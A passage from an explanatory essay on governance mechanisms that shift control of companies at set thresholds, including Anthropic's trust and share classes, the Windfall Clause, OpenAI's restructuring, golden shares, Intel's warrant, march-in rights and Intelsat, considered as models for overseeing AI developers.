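|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the single share | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
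| T | The trust, which holds the single share | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. A general vote fills the other three seats, and the founders control that vote because their share stays at 50.1 percent however many new shares Anthropic sells. Investors in the later funding rounds had previously elected a director of their own, but no such seat remained after the listing. The prospectus warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

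The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, whose figures also put 846.8 million shares at about 5 percent of the company. Together, the founders therefore own roughly a tenth of it. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, and they could do so without losing any Class F votes. Founder control of this kind is common, as 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's founders have less control than usual because they can't elect most of the board.

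A majority of the founders must also agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they don't, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so a dispute would temporarily give outside investors the influence they otherwise lack.

The founders' share has its own control trigger. It disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. This is a good threshold because it is easy to check, and the waiting period prevents a brief gap from ending the founders' control by accident. Public investors could then decide the elections for the seats that the trust does not fill. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the board would also split into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at a single meeting. Mowshowitz expects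 the founders to run Anthropic until the share disappears and the trust to run it afterwards, which would make the founders' departure a bigger transfer of control than any of the trust's own milestones.

The Class T share has no such sunset, but the prospectus provides for the possibility that Class T ends or that someone with no commitment to the mission acquires it. The directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, but without the body that was supposed to make them take that duty seriously.

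Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need a fully independent committee for nominations and governance, which seems almost perverse. Anthropic used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Observers disagree about who can now amend or end the trust. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, says that a supermajority of investors can. This matches the failsafe that Anthropic and its lawyers described in 2023. But loops found nothing in the pre-listing certificate that would let other shareholders override the trust. Under that certificate, Class T stock could be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. Mowshowitz, summarising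 the prospectus, writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different documents and partly different dates. Protecting the trust's share in the certificate doesn't protect the trustees if others can rewrite the trust agreement. If that agreement lets some group of stockholders replace the trustees or tell them how to vote, the group could do so first and then have the trust give whatever consent the certificate required. This is why loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to lie in the trust's own documents. In early October, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, to which the trust appears to be a party, was public.

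Mowshowitz's account is the best of the three guides to the position at the listing because it summarizes the prospectus, the only source that describes the new share classes. His account also offers a plausible purpose for Class E stock, which has no economic value and lets employees vote on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". It does not give the size of the vote. The place to look for the exact figure is the prospectus, which covers the detailed terms under "Our Governance Structure and Its Goals" and "Description of Capital Stock". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic also amended the filing before the listing, adding its third-quarter results and new text on AI safety.

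In any case, the listing changes what an investor override could mean. The override was designed to protect investors from the trustees, but if the old 75 percent threshold applied to general votes after the listing, no override could pass without the founders' support. The public's 49.9 percent would fall short, and the founders, with 50.1 percent, would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the public's votes.

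If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the trustees are largely the people the trustees exist to keep in check. OpenAI's experience suggests how that might go. Its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He was back four days later, after employees, who had no formal vote, threatened to leave and investors applied heavy pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Anthropic's founders and employees could make the same threat, and they would also have a legal procedure for overruling the trustees. Employees may still be a better check than investors, since they know the technology and many presumably joined because of the mission. But they also own stock, and they would be judging a dispute between trustees they may never have met and founders they work with every day.

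### Whether the trust has any real power

The override is the main reason to suspect that the trust is powerless, but there are others. According to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly by choosing directors, who supervise the executives who decide what to build and release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Loops also raises the possibility that the unpublished voting agreement requires the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

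The directors also have wide freedom to decide what benefits the public. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, say the structure gives the company wide leeway over how to measure that benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit costs the company money. A director who favoured a profitable release could sincerely argue that a safety-minded company does more good by staying ahead of its rivals, which is close to what Anthropic's founders have believed from the start.

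The trust still has some power over the company. A board can dismiss a chief executive, and the trust's four directors can outvote the other three if they agree. The trustees can remove directors they elected, which gives those directors a reason to listen to them. They can also request outside reviews of the company's risk reports without going through the board. These are real powers if the trustees are willing to use them at a bad moment for the company and keep all four seats filled, though their record on filling seats is mixed.

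The trust's defenders reply that somebody has to be able to stop the trustees too, and Morley and colleagues present the stockholder override as a safeguard against the trustees' own actions. The trustees choose their successors and face no electorate. Annual terms help only if trustees are willing to vote out their colleagues. The company, and stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, can enforce the trust agreement, but this does little about bad judgment that the agreement permits. Anthropic also thought it rare to get such a design right on the first try. Fried and Reiter go further and argue against such guardians in general.

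This reply justifies some check on the trustees, but it leaves open who should hold it. Investors would lose money if the trustees held back a profitable model, and founders and employees would be defending their own decisions. The trustees were chosen because they have no such stake in the outcome. A court or other outside body would have no stake either, but it would know less about AI and would probably act more slowly.

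Speed also matters for the trustees. An override takes time to organise, and the trust's directors keep their seats until the vote is complete. In those days or weeks, they could delay a release or dismiss an executive, and a later vote could reverse the decision but not recover the lost time. If Anthropic's founders and employees could vote within hours, the trustees might lose their power before their directors had met.

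## Passing profits above a ceiling to the public

A company can commit in advance to pass profits above a ceiling to the public while leaving its managers in place. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, affects who runs the company but takes no share of its profits. Supporters of a profit ceiling worry that a few shareholders could end up owning most of what AI produces, after it has taken many other people's jobs. A profit trigger is also simpler, because a company already counts its profits and nobody has to judge whether a model is dangerous.

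### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies bind themselves to give away part of any extremely large profits, and that they do so before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. The share depends on how large the profits are relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket:

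| Profits as a share of world output | Rate given away | Bracket if world output is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $100 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1 trillion to $10 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $10 trillion |

If Dunmore earned $2 trillion in such a year, it would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last trillion. It would give away $209 billion and keep about 90 percent of its profits.

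The low second bracket would raise little money, but it lets everyone see whether a company pays and whether the arrangement works before the sums become huge. Loan covenants offer the same benefit because they are triggered often. Because the rate never exceeds half, a company that signs always gains by earning more.

Like Dunmore's clause, this one is cheap to sign while its trigger is unlikely to fire, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. In their example, a company has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year, forever. Discounting at 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Discounting from 2060 to 2019 at that rate seems to give about $1.1 billion instead. Either amount is small for a company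 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year.

The low expected cost also makes the pledge easier to reconcile with directors' duties to the corporation. American courts give directors a lot of freedom over charitable giving and judge a decision by what was known at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when one valuation put the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

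A pledge might also make a race between AI companies less dangerous. In the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), companies that have all signed compete for a smaller prize, which should give them less reason to take risks to win it. The pledge doesn't affect their decisions until they think transformative AI is plausible, and by then it is no longer cheap to make.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would evade the clause through loopholes or clever accounting. Dunmore, for example, could pay inflated licence fees to a sister company that had not signed, and so report much smaller profits. They also accept that taxation might be better overall. They still argue for the clause because it needs the agreement of individual companies rather than political majorities, and because it could send money across borders, whereas most tax revenue stays in the country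 that collects it. The clause sets a profit threshold, but they leave open who would distribute the money.

The clause does not restrict how a company behaves before it earns windfall profits. A fifth of the marginal profits would be poor compensation for people harmed by the product that earned them.

### OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI adopted a stricter version of the idea in March 2019. It had begun as a nonprofit but expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The ceiling for first-round investors was 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019).

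OpenAI negotiated a separate cap on returns with each investor and expected the multiples to fall in later rounds, as the risk fell. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round.

OpenAI's cap was simpler than the Windfall Clause and much more severe. It applied to an investor's total return rather than to a year's profits, and it took 100 percent of any return above the ceiling. An investor who had reached the ceiling would have had no financial reason to care whether OpenAI earned more, but the nonprofit would have gained from every extra dollar once all the investors had reached theirs. To guard against conflicts of interest, OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake, and it barred those directors from votes where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including votes on payouts.

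The cap may have started to loosen well before OpenAI abolished it. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits", apparently for new investors. It also collects press reports from 2023 that the ceiling would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the ceiling would double in under four years and reach about six times its original level after ten, and an investment that started below it and grew more slowly would never reach it.

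### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was reconsidering the structure. The company had just raised $6.6 billion, then the largest venture capital round ever, and wanted much more. It wrote that investors putting in money on that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The following May, Altman said that demand for AI had far exceeded expectations and that easier access to capital would also help OpenAI buy other companies (Fortune, 2025).

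The best evidence for the company's case is that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on the restructuring (SiliconANGLE, *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake*, 2025). This condition shows that a major investor wanted the change, but not which part of it mattered. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* says complexity probably didn't deter investors more than the caps did. If investors pushed to remove the caps, they presumably expected returns above them, which the caps reserved for the nonprofit.

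OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now hold the same type of ordinary stock, with no ceiling on returns. At closing, the Foundation held 26 percent of the stock, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

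The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain more shares later. If OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation gets additional shares, and the higher the price is then, the more it gets. *Our structure* does not give the number of shares. The terms published by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who reviewed the deal, mention neither the 26 percent nor the warrant, so both rest on OpenAI's own account. However, California's decision not to object was conditional on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit.

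### What the public gave up

Suppose that the old caps would have limited all the investors and employees together to $100 billion. The nonprofit's share then depends on the total that the company eventually pays out to its owners:

| Total payout | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
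| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The two arrangements are equally good for the public at about $135 billion, or $100 billion divided by 0.74. The public does better with the stake below that amount and with the cap above it. These calculations ignore the warrant, which would give the Foundation more in the best outcomes.

They also assume that the cap would have stayed at $100 billion. If it had risen by 20 percent a year for ten years, it would have reached $619 billion, and a $1 trillion payout would have left the nonprofit $381 billion instead of $900 billion. That is still more than $260 billion, but much of the loss would have come from the earlier, less publicized change that let the cap rise.

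Whether the exchange was fair depends mainly on how likely the enormous payouts are. If the only possible payouts were $100 billion and $1 trillion, the original cap would be worth more to the nonprofit on average than its stake whenever the larger payout had more than about a 4 percent chance. At 10 percent, the cap would be worth $90 billion and the stake $49 billion. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the larger payout becomes more likely when it can raise enough capital, but with these numbers the restructuring would have to raise the chance from 10 percent to about 27 percent for the nonprofit to break even.

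OpenAI's own 2019 forecast strengthens the critics' case. The company expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees. If the total payout had been 100 times what it owed them, the nonprofit would have received 99 percent. The money may also matter most to the public if OpenAI succeeds on that scale, because that is when AI is most likely to have replaced much human work.

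The stake also lets the nonprofit raise money much sooner, an advantage missing from the table. The nonprofit can sell shares or borrow against them, whereas under the cap it might have waited decades for investors to collect their returns first. Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI's risks. So far the Foundation has spent very little of its wealth. A tax filing reported by The New York Times, and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), records about $41 million in grants during 2025.

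### How much the warrant restores

The same filing values the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. If those rights are the warrant, as seems likely, the warrant was worth about a fifth as much as the ordinary stake. That is a substantial addition, but the two together would still be far less than a claim on all profits above a ceiling.

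Tenfold growth over 15 years requires the share price to rise by an average of 16.6 percent a year. A 26 percent stake worth $130 billion implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion at closing, so the threshold would be $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. By 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. The share price will have risen by less than this valuation suggests, because part of any increase after a funding round is the new investors' money.

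A share price is easy to check once a company is listed, and Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. The warrant's weakness is that it depends on the price on a single date. If the price rose twelvefold by 2035 and then slipped to nine times its starting level by October 2040, the Foundation would apparently get nothing from the warrant. Shareholders who stood to be diluted would also have a reason to want a low price that autumn. Averaging the price over the final year or two would reduce both problems.

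OpenAI could also have kept a claim on extreme profits without keeping the old caps. The Windfall Clause works with ordinary shares, and its rates are far lower than the 100 percent that OpenAI's investors faced. A company that needed to sell conventional equity could still promise a fifth of its profits above 1 percent of world output. Investors would probably pay somewhat less for the shares, and the size of the discount would show how seriously they took the possibility of such profits.

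### The Foundation's power over the company

The restructuring also gave the Foundation control that does not depend on any threshold. Under the memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group. It can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, issue other shares with the right to vote for directors.

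The attorneys general paid particular attention to safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is stronger than any in the Windfall Clause and, on paper, stronger than those of Anthropic's trustees.

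The people who hold these powers are largely the people they are supposed to oversee. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman. Only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, served solely on the Foundation's board, though a second director was to do the same within a year. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of OpenAI's nonprofit critics, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but he returned within days, which gives little assurance that another dismissal would last.

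The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate before halting an important model. Almost all of its wealth is OpenAI stock, so a halt could cost it billions of dollars that it had planned to spend on medical research. The old cap would have created a similar temptation once investors had reached their ceilings, but until then the nonprofit had much less to lose from a delay. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, though it must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to end its sole right to appoint the company's directors.

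## Governments and international bodies as holders of the trigger

People who favour public control argue that if a technology could endanger a whole society, or decide who holds power in it, only someone that society can vote out has the right to take it over. They see the people who oversee Anthropic and OpenAI as disqualified because the public did not choose them. A government can also bind, inspect and punish companies that never signed a contract. Where the danger crosses borders, the argument calls for an authority broader than any one government, because American voters have no more mandate to decide for Kenya than Anthropic's trustees do.

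American officials once applied this reasoning to atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of the country's fissile material. The same year, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the controls came into force. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before the controls took effect, and the plan failed partly because the two countries disagreed over which should make concessions first.

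A government that waits for an emergency may also lack the power to act. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. A state that wants to take control at a threshold should have a law or contract in place beforehand.

### Golden shares in Europe

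A golden share is a share, usually held by a state, whose veto or appointment rights are out of proportion to its economic value. Margaret Thatcher's government popularized the device in the 1980s, when it often kept one special share, with a face value of £1, in the state companies it sold. These shares typically stopped any single investor from owning more than 15 percent of the company, or required the government's consent for the sale of important assets.

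Most of these rights were standing vetoes that applied from the day of the sale, whatever the company did next. The government's special share in the oil company Britoil was closer to a control trigger. It had no effect until somebody tried to take control of the company, at which point the government could outvote all the other shareholders. But a state that is able to enforce its rights may still prefer a deal. When BP bid for Britoil in the winter of 1987–88, the government had the votes to frustrate the bid, but let BP have the company in return for assurances, including some about its Scottish operations. In 1989 the government also gave up its share in the carmaker Jaguar more than a year before it was due to expire, and Ford bought the company.

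From 2002 the European Court of Justice struck down many golden shares because they restricted the free movement of capital between countries. The rulings depended on how much discretion a government had kept. France's share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine required an investor to get a minister's approval before its stake passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company. France lost because the rules gave no criteria for the minister's decision, so investors could not know what would satisfy him. Belgium won on the same day because its minister could object to certain dealings in gas pipelines and other strategic assets only afterwards, within a short deadline, and for reasons connected with the country's energy supply that a court could review.

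Britain lost in 2003 over its share in the airport operator BAA, having argued that the restrictions were ordinary company law. Germany lost in 2007 over a special statute for Volkswagen, which capped any shareholder's votes at 20 percent and gave public authorities seats on the supervisory board. Some government shares in defence companies survive because European law gives governments more room to protect essential security interests. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) mentions Britain's share in BAE Systems and France's in Thales.

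### The American share in U.S. Steel

The United States obtained its first golden share in June 2025, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review. Japan's Nippon Steel had agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds. President Trump reopened the case and allowed the deal on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. They signed it, and U.S. Steel issued the share to the government.

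The share pays no dividends, and the government cannot sell it. It lets the government appoint and remove one director, and the company needs consent for the following decisions:

- reducing or delaying the roughly $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest by 2028
- changing U.S. Steel's name, moving its headquarters or making it a foreign company
- moving production or jobs out of the United States
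- closing or idling plants, with some exceptions
- making a significant purchase of a competing American business
- certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing

Some of these protections expire. According to Newsio (2025), the veto over cuts to employees' base salaries lasts through 2030. Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision* (2025) reports that the protection against closures ends in 2027 for the Granite City plant in Illinois and in 2035 for U.S. Steel's other plants. The law firm Weil notes that the share also gives the government no say over Nippon Steel's operations outside the American business.

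Unusually, US Steel's charter refers to Donald J. Trump by name, and requires written consent from him or a person he designates for as long as he is president. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. The Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) reports that the White House, when asked about this wording, said the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but the charter's text contradicts this.

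The government's first reported use of the veto came within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, where it had idled the last working blast furnace two years earlier. It promised not to lay off any of the roughly 800 workers or cut their pay. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told the company that Trump would use the share, and U.S. Steel said it would keep supplying the plant "indefinitely". The Harvard article describes this as an exercise of the veto, but the White House said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", which was apparently enough. U.S. Steel declined to discuss the matter. The benefit to national security is less clear, since the company had planned to concentrate the work at its plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana.

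The second use was the appointment of David Shapiro to U.S. Steel's board. Trump (2025) made it in a letter to the company of 20 November 2025, which also named William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, to exercise the vetoes. The companies had described the seat as one for an independent director. Shapiro, a serving Commerce Department lawyer, was independent of Nippon Steel but not of the government.

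The share may also have affected decisions even when nobody invoked it. In 2026, U.S. Steel negotiated a new contract with the United Steelworkers, the union that had opposed the takeover. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), a republished Bloomberg Law report, quotes labour experts who thought the share gave the union protections it would otherwise have had to bargain for. They also expected a company with less freedom to change its investment plans to be more cautious about wages. WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026) reports a tentative agreement in November that covers more than 10,000 workers and includes $4.5 billion of investment at unionised sites. It is unclear how much the share contributed to these terms, because Nippon Steel had already promised to invest more than twice as much.

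The U.S. Steel share is a standing veto, so unlike a control trigger, it does not require anyone to measure whether the company has crossed a threshold. It also gives the government regular practice in using its rights. But the veto restricts the company from the first day, including in years when it poses no danger. A veto also can only block actions. The government can keep U.S. Steel from closing a plant, but the listed rights do not let it order the company to relight a furnace. If a government held such a share in Dunmore, it could block the sale of a reactor design to a foreign buyer but could not make the company build a second containment wall.

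### Intel's warrant

The American government has the right to buy more of the chipmaker Intel if the company crosses a threshold. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion, mostly from grants awarded earlier, for up to 433.3 million shares, or about 10 percent of the company. It also received a warrant to buy up to 240.5 million more at $20 each. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, the government can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. The warrant expires in August 2030, five years after the deal closed.

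This trigger is meant never to fire. DealStreetAsia's *Intel received $5.7b from US government for 10% stake under Trump deal* (2025) reports that Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, described the stake as an incentive for Intel to keep control of the foundry. The incentive's strength depends on Intel's share price. If the shares were at $50 when Intel sold the foundry, the government could pay $4.8 billion for stock worth about $12 billion, and the other shareholders would bear most of the $7.2 billion difference. If they were at $15, the government would have no reason to buy at $20. The penalty would therefore disappear when Intel was struggling and had the most reason to sell.

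Ownership of 51 percent is a good threshold because Intel's filings should show whether it has been crossed, though people could still dispute which factories and contracts belong to the foundry. The government would receive money more than control, because it must vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, except on matters that threaten its agreement or relationship with the company.

The rest of the contract favours the government in ways a private investor could rarely obtain. The Commerce Department can amend the agreement by itself to comply with future changes in federal law. Intel warned its shareholders that enforcing a contract against the government is "inherently uncertain", and that the courts or Congress might find the deal unauthorised. Intel also placed 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, to be released as the government pays $3.2 billion for a separate programme called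 Secure Enclave. If the government doesn't pay the full amount, for whatever reason, it still gets half of the unreleased shares for nothing. If it paid none of the money, it would receive about 79 million shares.

The deal also cancelled two older triggers. Under its 2024 grant agreement, Intel had to reach project milestones before it received money, and had to share part of its cash flow with the government once a project earned more than a set amount. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August records the removal of both terms. Taxpayers exchanged a claim on the profits of successful factories, which resembled a small Windfall Clause, for ordinary shares in the whole company. OpenAI's nonprofit made a similar exchange two months later.

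Intel may not have had much choice. Court documents reported in November 2026 describe the Commerce Department pressing the company to accept the terms and warning that "rejection will have consequences" (Stan, 2026, *Rejection will have consequences*). The documents come from a lawsuit that Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, brought against the board and the department (TechSpot, 2026, *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*). A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. In Aghion and Bolton's theory, a founder accepts a control trigger because the project would get no money without it. Intel had already won the grants, so the theory gives little reason to think these terms made both sides better off.

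### March-in rights, a power left unused

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 contains a much older American trigger. It lets universities and companies own the patents on inventions they make with federal money. In return, the agency that provided the money may "march in": it can require the owner to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms, or grant the licence itself. The act allows this under any of four conditions:

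- The owner is not taking effective steps, within a reasonable time, to bring the invention into practical use.
- The licence is necessary to meet health or safety needs that the owner is not reasonably satisfying.
- The licence is necessary to meet requirements for public use that federal regulations specify.
- The owner has broken the act's rules on manufacturing in the United States.

From 1980 until at least the summer of 2025, no agency completed a march-in. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, rejected the petitions it received. In 1997 the medical device company CellPro asked for a licence to Johns Hopkins University patents that a court had found it infringed. The NIH decided that Hopkins and its licensee were already bringing the technology to patients. In 2004 campaigners petitioned over the HIV drug Norvir, whose maker had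 raised its price fivefold. The NIH replied that patients could get the drug and that pricing was a matter for Congress. It gave a similar answer in 2023 about Xtandi, an expensive prostate cancer drug.

The 2010 petition over Fabrazyme is harder to dismiss as a complaint about prices, because contamination at a factory had left patients with a rare inherited disease on reduced doses. There was plainly an unmet health need, but the NIH still refused because another manufacturer would have needed years of testing and approval before it could supply the drug. A licence gives the legal right to make something, but not the factory or the skill. A government that took over an AI developer's patents, or even its models, would have the same difficulty if the engineers left.

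The act lets the agency decide what "reasonable" and "effective" mean, so the same agency judges whether the owner has met a condition and receives the power to act. Agencies that depend on good relations with universities and drug companies have had little reason to find a violation. Under two of the four conditions, the agency's decision also takes effect only after the owner has exhausted its appeals. In December 2023 the Biden administration published a draft framework that would have let agencies consider price, but it did not lead to a march-in either.

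A government can use a power as a threat without exercising it. In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard University that his department was starting the march-in process over its federally funded patents. The Trump administration was then in a much wider dispute with Harvard, over matters that had little to do with whether anyone was using the inventions. Supporters of march-in rights had urged the government for decades to be bolder, but they probably did not want the rights used in a dispute like this.

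### Intelsat and the shrinking American vote

Governments can also share control and agree in advance how it will shift between them. The best precedent is Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. In 1964 the United States had a commanding lead in the technology. Its partners wanted a say but could not yet build much themselves, and nobody knew how the business would develop. So the countries signed interim agreements and committed to negotiate permanent ones by the end of the decade.

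Under the interim terms, each member's votes matched its share of the investment. Comsat, a company Congress had created to represent the United States, held 61 percent and also managed the system. New members would dilute everyone's share, but together they could take at most 17 percent, so Comsat's share could not fall below 50.6 percent. Comsat still could not act alone on important decisions, which needed votes exceeding the largest member's own by 12.5 percentage points. With 61 percent, it had to find partners holding another 12.5 percent. The other members could not outvote Comsat even if they all agreed.

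Talks on the permanent agreements began in 1969, and the agreements took effect in February 1973, about three years later than the members had planned. They tied each member's investment and votes to how much it used the satellites, with regular adjustments. No member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the board. By the end of the 1970s, Intelsat's own staff had replaced Comsat as manager. As other countries sent more traffic, the American share kept falling, to roughly a fifth by the late 1990s.

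The United States lost its majority by agreement but still got much of what it wanted. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had global coverage by July 1969. Usage was a convenient measure because the organisation already recorded it for billing. The adjustments were also small. A member whose share of traffic fell from 24 to 23 percent in a year lost about one percentage point of its votes, so it had little reason to fight over the measurement. Dunmore's investors, by contrast, would lose their majority on a single day.

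*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) argues that an international project to build AGI could learn from Intelsat. Earlier writers often took as their model the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. The paper considers Intelsat a valuable addition because AGI, like satellite communication, would have mainly commercial uses but great strategic importance. It concludes that Intelsat worked better for both the United States and its allies than the United States acting alone would have.

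The analogy helps most with the problem of getting a leading country to sign. In 1964 the United States could join with a majority and put off the hardest bargaining until everyone knew more. But it needed its partners then in a way it might not for AI. A telephone call by satellite requires a ground station at the other end, and foreign governments controlled those stations and the telephone networks behind them. A country with the strongest AI could use it at home without anyone's permission. Its allies would have to offer something else, such as chipmaking equipment, electricity, money or a promise not to build a rival.

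Voting by use would also have a different effect, because if the Americans used most of the AI, the formula would raise their share of the votes when other countries most wanted it to fall. Intelsat also needed some protection from competition. Its members had to consult it before using a rival international system, but the Soviet Union still built its own network with its allies, and a private American competitor launched a satellite in 1988. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Competing satellites mostly made calls cheaper, but a rival AGI project could defeat the purpose of having an international one.

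### What states could take from AI developers

Most current proposals for AI would let a government block a model without owning its developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that would let the American government stop risky training. Developers would also have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside their laboratories. They would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

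The blocking power resembles a control trigger for a single decision. If the government finds the risk too high, the company loses the right to continue a training run but keeps control of everything else. The waiting period is a conduct rule with no holder, like the capability thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy.

Much depends on who decides that a risk is too high. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the bill too weak, according to The Next Web's report that month, and Anthropic said it would rewrite a separate passage overriding some state laws. A judge would have no stake in the decision, which avoids the conflict of interest that FINMA had over Credit Suisse. But the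 developer would hold most of the evidence, and the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, perhaps before anyone had finished building the model. That standard protects the developer from a hostile administration, but it may also prevent a sensible one from blocking a dangerous model.

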